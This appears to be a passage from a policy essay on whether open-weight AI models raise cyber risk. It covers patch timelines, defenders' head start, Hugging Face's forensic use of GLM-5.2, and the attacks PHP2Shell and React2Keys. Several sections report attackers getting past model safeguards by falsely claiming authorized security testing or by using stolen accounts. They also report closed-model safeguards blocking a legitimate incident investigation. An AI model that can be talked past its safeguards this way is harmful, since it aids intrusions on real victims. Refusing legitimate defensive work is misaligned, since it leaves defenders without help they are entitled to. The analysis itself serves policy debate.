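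The calculation covers only one fix at a time, and AI is producing many more fixes. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT teams often have to test patches to avoid crashes and then shut systems down to install them. If more patches mean a longer wait for each, finding more flaws could leave systems exposed to each one for longer.

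The calculation also leaves out the time attackers need to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But attackers who find a flaw themselves don't have to wait for the fix.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move them from test versions to users faster. But Stanley's overloaded projects were struggling to handle so many reports in private. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. That takes longer, but it protects users even if they are slow to update.

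### What the head start protects

Early access to a closed model gives defenders a head start, but it protects users only from flaws that defenders fix and users patch before a comparable open model is released. Fasano and colleagues put the time between Mythos Preview and a comparable open model, GLM-5.3, at five months, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for earlier open models.

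Suppose a fix takes 14 days to write, 19 to release and 11 to install, or 44 days in all. These delays come from different software, so the sum is only an illustration. Defenders with a 150-day head start would then have 106 days to find, confirm and report a flaw, and those with a four-month head start would have about 76. For a device updated twice a year, the fix could take 213 days, longer than even a seven-month head start.

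Anthropic's scan of open-source software suggests that much of the head start went unused in open-source projects. On November 2, more than two months after GLM-5.3 was announced, about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known fix. Not all of these flaws are severe, and GLM-5.3 might not find the same ones. Anthropic's partners may well have done better, because they were fixing their own code.

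Another closed model shortened the lead much sooner. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 mattered less than an equally capable open model would have, because OpenAI's safeguards still applied to it.

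### Defenders who are not on the list

Glasswing grew to roughly 200 vetted organizations, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open models, was not one of them when intruders broke into its systems in July 2026. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI revealed that its models had been involved, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to attack software.

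Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains why the company used an open model to investigate an intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had already detected the intrusion, but the team needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruders had done. The team first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack code. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

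The Hugging Face team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. The work helped Hugging Face clean up after the intrusion, but the company does not credit GLM-5.2 with detecting it.

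Hugging Face has an interest in the success of open models, and this is a single case. But the company describes specifically what failed and why, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on closed models.

ORF Middle East, a think tank, recommends that most countries build their cyber defense on open models. It argues that nobody drawing up a list of approved defenders can anticipate who will be attacked next, and that few organizations in developing countries can get onto such a list.

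The argument is stronger for emergencies than for routine work. A company that wants to check its own code can use an ordinary closed model, as the 2,100 patches made with Opus 4.7 show. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards, and Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The benefit of open weights to defenders has to be measured against these alternatives, just as the NTIA defined marginal risk relative to existing tools.

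By that measure, open weights add most for defenders who cannot wait for approval or are not allowed to send their data to another company. They also protect against losing access, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. SecureWorld reports that in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5, the public version of its strongest model, three days after its release.

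A small organization may not have the hardware to run GLM-5.2, however, because the model has about 753 billion parameters. According to noze, one program can run it with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as needed, but this makes it slower. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

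## What real attacks show and how experts read them

Real attacks would show that open weights have made people less safe only if the attackers used an open-weight model, could not have done the same with a closed model or ordinary tools, and caused more harm than defenders prevented with open-weight models. No attack described below meets all three conditions.

Investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used, because a model run on the attacker's own machine leaves no record with its developer. They may have little evidence beyond the style of the code unless the attackers leave their servers exposed.

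Even when an attacker is known to have used an open model, the release of its weights may not have mattered. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights, but they also sell access to models on their own servers, where they could monitor customers and ban accounts. The release matters only if the attacker runs a downloaded copy or rents one from another host.

Prevented harm is harder still to count. When a company fixes a flaw before anyone attacks it, there is no incident to report.

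### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). These closed models helped defenders find the flaws, but a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

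Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, giving attackers a head start even on people who updated at once. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the security company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the release.

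Many people feared mass break-ins, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Attackers tried the flaws widely once the fixes were out, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation by October 26. Three days later, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). Experts told Greig that attackers would have to customize most exploits to the target, which helps explain the small number.

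The most serious known case involved firewalls, which guard the edge of a company's network. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese campaign that combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux to take full control of the devices. The attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 in four countries. They broke into 24 or 25, depending on the account, and moved into the internal network of an organization affiliated with the US government. Jones's *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls.

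Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the attackers' infrastructure, along with an attack platform set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style and consistency of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them, but Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote them or the exploit. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) relies on the same clues. Neither account establishes whether the attackers ran the Chinese models themselves or used them as hosted services.

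In December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been an emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins could mean that defenders acted in time, that the exploit was hard to adapt, or that intruders are waiting. On 22 of the 24 firewalls in Greig's account, the attackers only left a backdoor.

### React2Keys

A campaign the following month exploited a much older flaw and did far more damage. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* that between November 9 and 19, attackers stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and access tokens from over 19,000 servers belonging to more than 400 organizations. The security company CloudSEK uncovered the operation by getting into the attackers' infrastructure, and describes it in *React2Keys* as fully automated.

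The attackers used React2Shell, a flaw in the popular website-building toolkit React. React's developers had announced the flaw in December 2025, and the US government added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that month. Working exploits were widely available, including one in Metasploit, the toolkit the NTIA had cited two years earlier as a reason to doubt that open models added much risk. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) also reports that the attackers left behind a key that let them return even after the owner patched the server.

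AI therefore wasn't needed to find the flaw or build the exploit. In Faisal's account, it checked which stolen credentials still worked, estimated their value and sorted them. This could still increase the harm, because a thief with 50,000 credentials may not have time to test them all by hand.

*AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that CloudSEK identified six AI tools, each with its own role. Neither Cimpanu nor Faisal gives evidence that any of them was open-weight. Faisal reports that the attackers used stolen Claude Code credentials to run requests at the victims' expense. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) likewise says that victims paid for most of the operation.

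Stolen accounts weaken the argument that closed models are safer than open weights because their developers can ban abusive customers. In this case, the customer on record was a victim. If an attacker can use a strong closed model through a stolen account, a freely downloadable model adds less to what the attacker can do.

### Attacks linked to open models

The clearest evidence of open-model misuse comes from the security company CrowdStrike. It found that four hacking groups used versions of Claude and of DeepSeek's open-weight models between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. One group compromised at least 15 organizations while targeting health care in Argentina. Two of the groups showed little technical skill but still broke into several targets.

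All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming the work was authorized security testing. That worked on a closed model too, so the case doesn't show that the groups needed open weights. Most of the models they used were versions of Claude.

Other attackers also used commercial services. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations against governments and companies between September 24 and October 14, and gained some access in 48. The operator paid for the AI through six subscription accounts and kept 16 more identities on a coding service to reduce costs. VULONE considers these accounts' billing and identity records the best way to identify the operator, and using a downloaded model would not create such records.

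| Case | AI linked to the attackers | Reported damage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups, May–August | Claude, DeepSeek | Health care and government targets in Latin America | Bot Mutiny |
| One operator, September–October | Hosted AI accounts | Some access in 48 of 66 operations | VULONE |
| Firewall campaign, October | Claude Code, DeepSeek, Kimi | 24 or 25 devices | Dream, Greig |
| React2Keys, November | Six tools; stolen Claude Code access | Over 50,000 credentials | Cimpanu, Faisal |

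Two more cases involve closed models. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to break into 14 companies. *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes thefts from four organizations.

In all four cases in the table, investigators learned about the AI from the attackers' own files or servers, where traces of a local model could also have turned up. The frequent use of closed models is therefore more informative than it would be if the cases had come from those models' developers looking for misuse. But the sample is biased toward careless attackers, who left their servers open, and careful ones may be more likely to run models privately. The security companies behind these reports also sell protection against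 such attacks, so they have an interest in drawing attention to them.

None of these cases is known to involve GLM-5.3, the strongest open model. Most or all of CrowdStrike's cases happened before the model's weights were released, so they show little about what attackers can do with it.

### What Anthropic, Lambert and Saxe conclude

Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, say that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, because it can build complete exploits and its safeguards did not stop misuse. Evidence from real attacks neither confirms nor refutes this. React2Keys didn't require a new exploit, so GLM-5.3's main strength, building exploits, would have added little. The firewall campaign used a new exploit adapted to particular versions of the device's software. An open model that can build such exploits could let less skilled groups carry out similar attacks,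 but the attackers in this case showed considerable skill and preparation.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, is less worried. In an earlier essay, he argued that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". By the time he wrote it, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that events would soon disprove the prediction that opponents of open weights were making.

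A run of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software then came to light, and some called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting disaster. He also stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

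PHP2Shell is weak evidence against Lambert because defenders found the flaws with closed models. The limited exploitation fits his point about the many steps between a flaw and real harm. But some of the warnings he criticized were more qualified than his summary suggests. Anthropic had written in April that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread, and a month or two with little exploitation can't refute that. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", which is easier to test.

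Joshua Saxe, who has worked on AI security at Meta, the developer of the open Llama models, opposes restrictions on both open and closed models. Saxe (2026) argued in July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. He argued that defenders also have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, while skilled attackers have less to gain because they can already break into almost any organization. He concluded that limiting access to the best models would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open models that are only months behind the best ones.

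Saxe also thought attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. The later cases count against this, since attackers talked their way past safeguards, bought multiple accounts or stole other people's. These cases make open weights look less decisive for attackers, but they also weaken Saxe's proposal to offer strong closed models widely and rely on monitoring to catch abuse.

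### What a few quiet months can show

Whether a few months without catastrophe count as evidence depends on how often the pessimistic view predicts one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that GLM-5.3 causes occasional disasters and that it causes none. If disasters would come at random, once every T months on average, the probability of the pessimistic view after t months without one is:

e^(−t/T) / (1 + e^(−t/T))

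By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about three months. If the pessimistic view implies one disaster a month on average, three months without one lower the probability that the view is correct from 50% to about 5%. If it implies one every six months, the probability falls only to 38%, and if it implies one every two years, only to 47%.

The calculation assumes that attackers adopt a model at once and that the public quickly learns what they did. If attackers needed two months to build tools around GLM-5.3, only one month would count as evidence, and the probability in the six-month case would be 46%. The quiet period is therefore good evidence against an immediate collapse but not against rarer or slower harm.

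How quiet these months were is also debatable. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert considered this a poor indicator because the crypto industry has a long history of such thefts. In early December, Cimpanu reported AI attacks on Canadian government networks and a US investigation into AI hacks at federal agencies. These incidents are relevant to open weights only if investigators can link them to open models.

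### Whether the advantages reach slow patchers

Saxe's argument is about defenders as a group, but attackers need to breach only the weakest ones. More computing power at large technology companies does not protect a server whose owner never updates it. In React2Keys, more than 19,000 servers were still vulnerable about 11 months after a fix became available.

The PHP flaws were also easier for some owners to deal with than for others. Large websites could limit access while they patched. Arghire noted that many other servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Owners of firewalls that contain PHP generally have to wait for the manufacturer's update. Greig quotes one expert who urged owners to replace affected devices that no longer get updates.

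Saxe recognizes this problem and wants defenders to use AI to fix the basic, neglected weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including exposed administration pages and software with known flaws. Both campaigns support that priority, but they also show that defenders have not yet used their greater resources to protect everyone.

*Tipping the Scales* (September 2025), by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines the obstacles to defensive use of AI. React2Keys supports that focus, since the victims had a fix and only needed to install it. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026), Zhuo and colleagues argue that cheap attacks at scale require defenders to build their own offensive agents, which are AI systems that attack software to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

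The VULONE case supports the premise that attacks are cheap, because one operator could pursue 66 targets with subscription accounts. The PHP audits support part of the remedy, since AI helped defenders find serious flaws. In React2Keys, however, an offensive agent would have given the victims little information that an ordinary scanner could not. It would have helped only if someone had acted on its warning or let it install the update.

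### Policy on weights since 2024

Developers have tried giving defenders a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted users access to closed models with fewer restrictions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while security partners tested the model. Two weeks is long enough to find flaws and warn some maintainers, but often too short for maintainers to write fixes and for users to install them. A longer delay would help more if maintainers could keep up with the reports.

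The Trump administration has let developers decide whether to release model weights, but it ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5, a closed model. A similar order for an open model would not disable the copies people had already downloaded.

The leading open models come from Chinese companies, so a US ban on publishing weights would leave GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and their successors available. A ban could still delay the spread of the strongest capabilities. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had an open model of that level about five months before GLM-5.3. A ban would have preserved that time for defenders. Banning the release of an American model no better than the Chinese ones already available would achieve almost nothing.

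It would also make organizations that need a model on their own machines depend more on Chinese developers. Saxe considers this more dangerous than the help American open models would give attackers, because companies increasingly let models run commands on their servers. He therefore wants American companies to release stronger weights. He doesn't estimate either risk, and the attacks described here don't provide an estimate. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would reduce this dependence, but defenders like Hugging Face would have to comply while criminals could ignore it.

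The US could instead require cloud companies to check who rents the hardware needed for the largest models. This would work wherever the weights came from, although attackers could rent abroad or use stolen accounts, as they did in React2Keys. China has more direct influence over future releases because it can regulate the companies that make them. Saxe doubts that the two countries could cooperate well enough to stop these capabilities from spreading, given their record on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.
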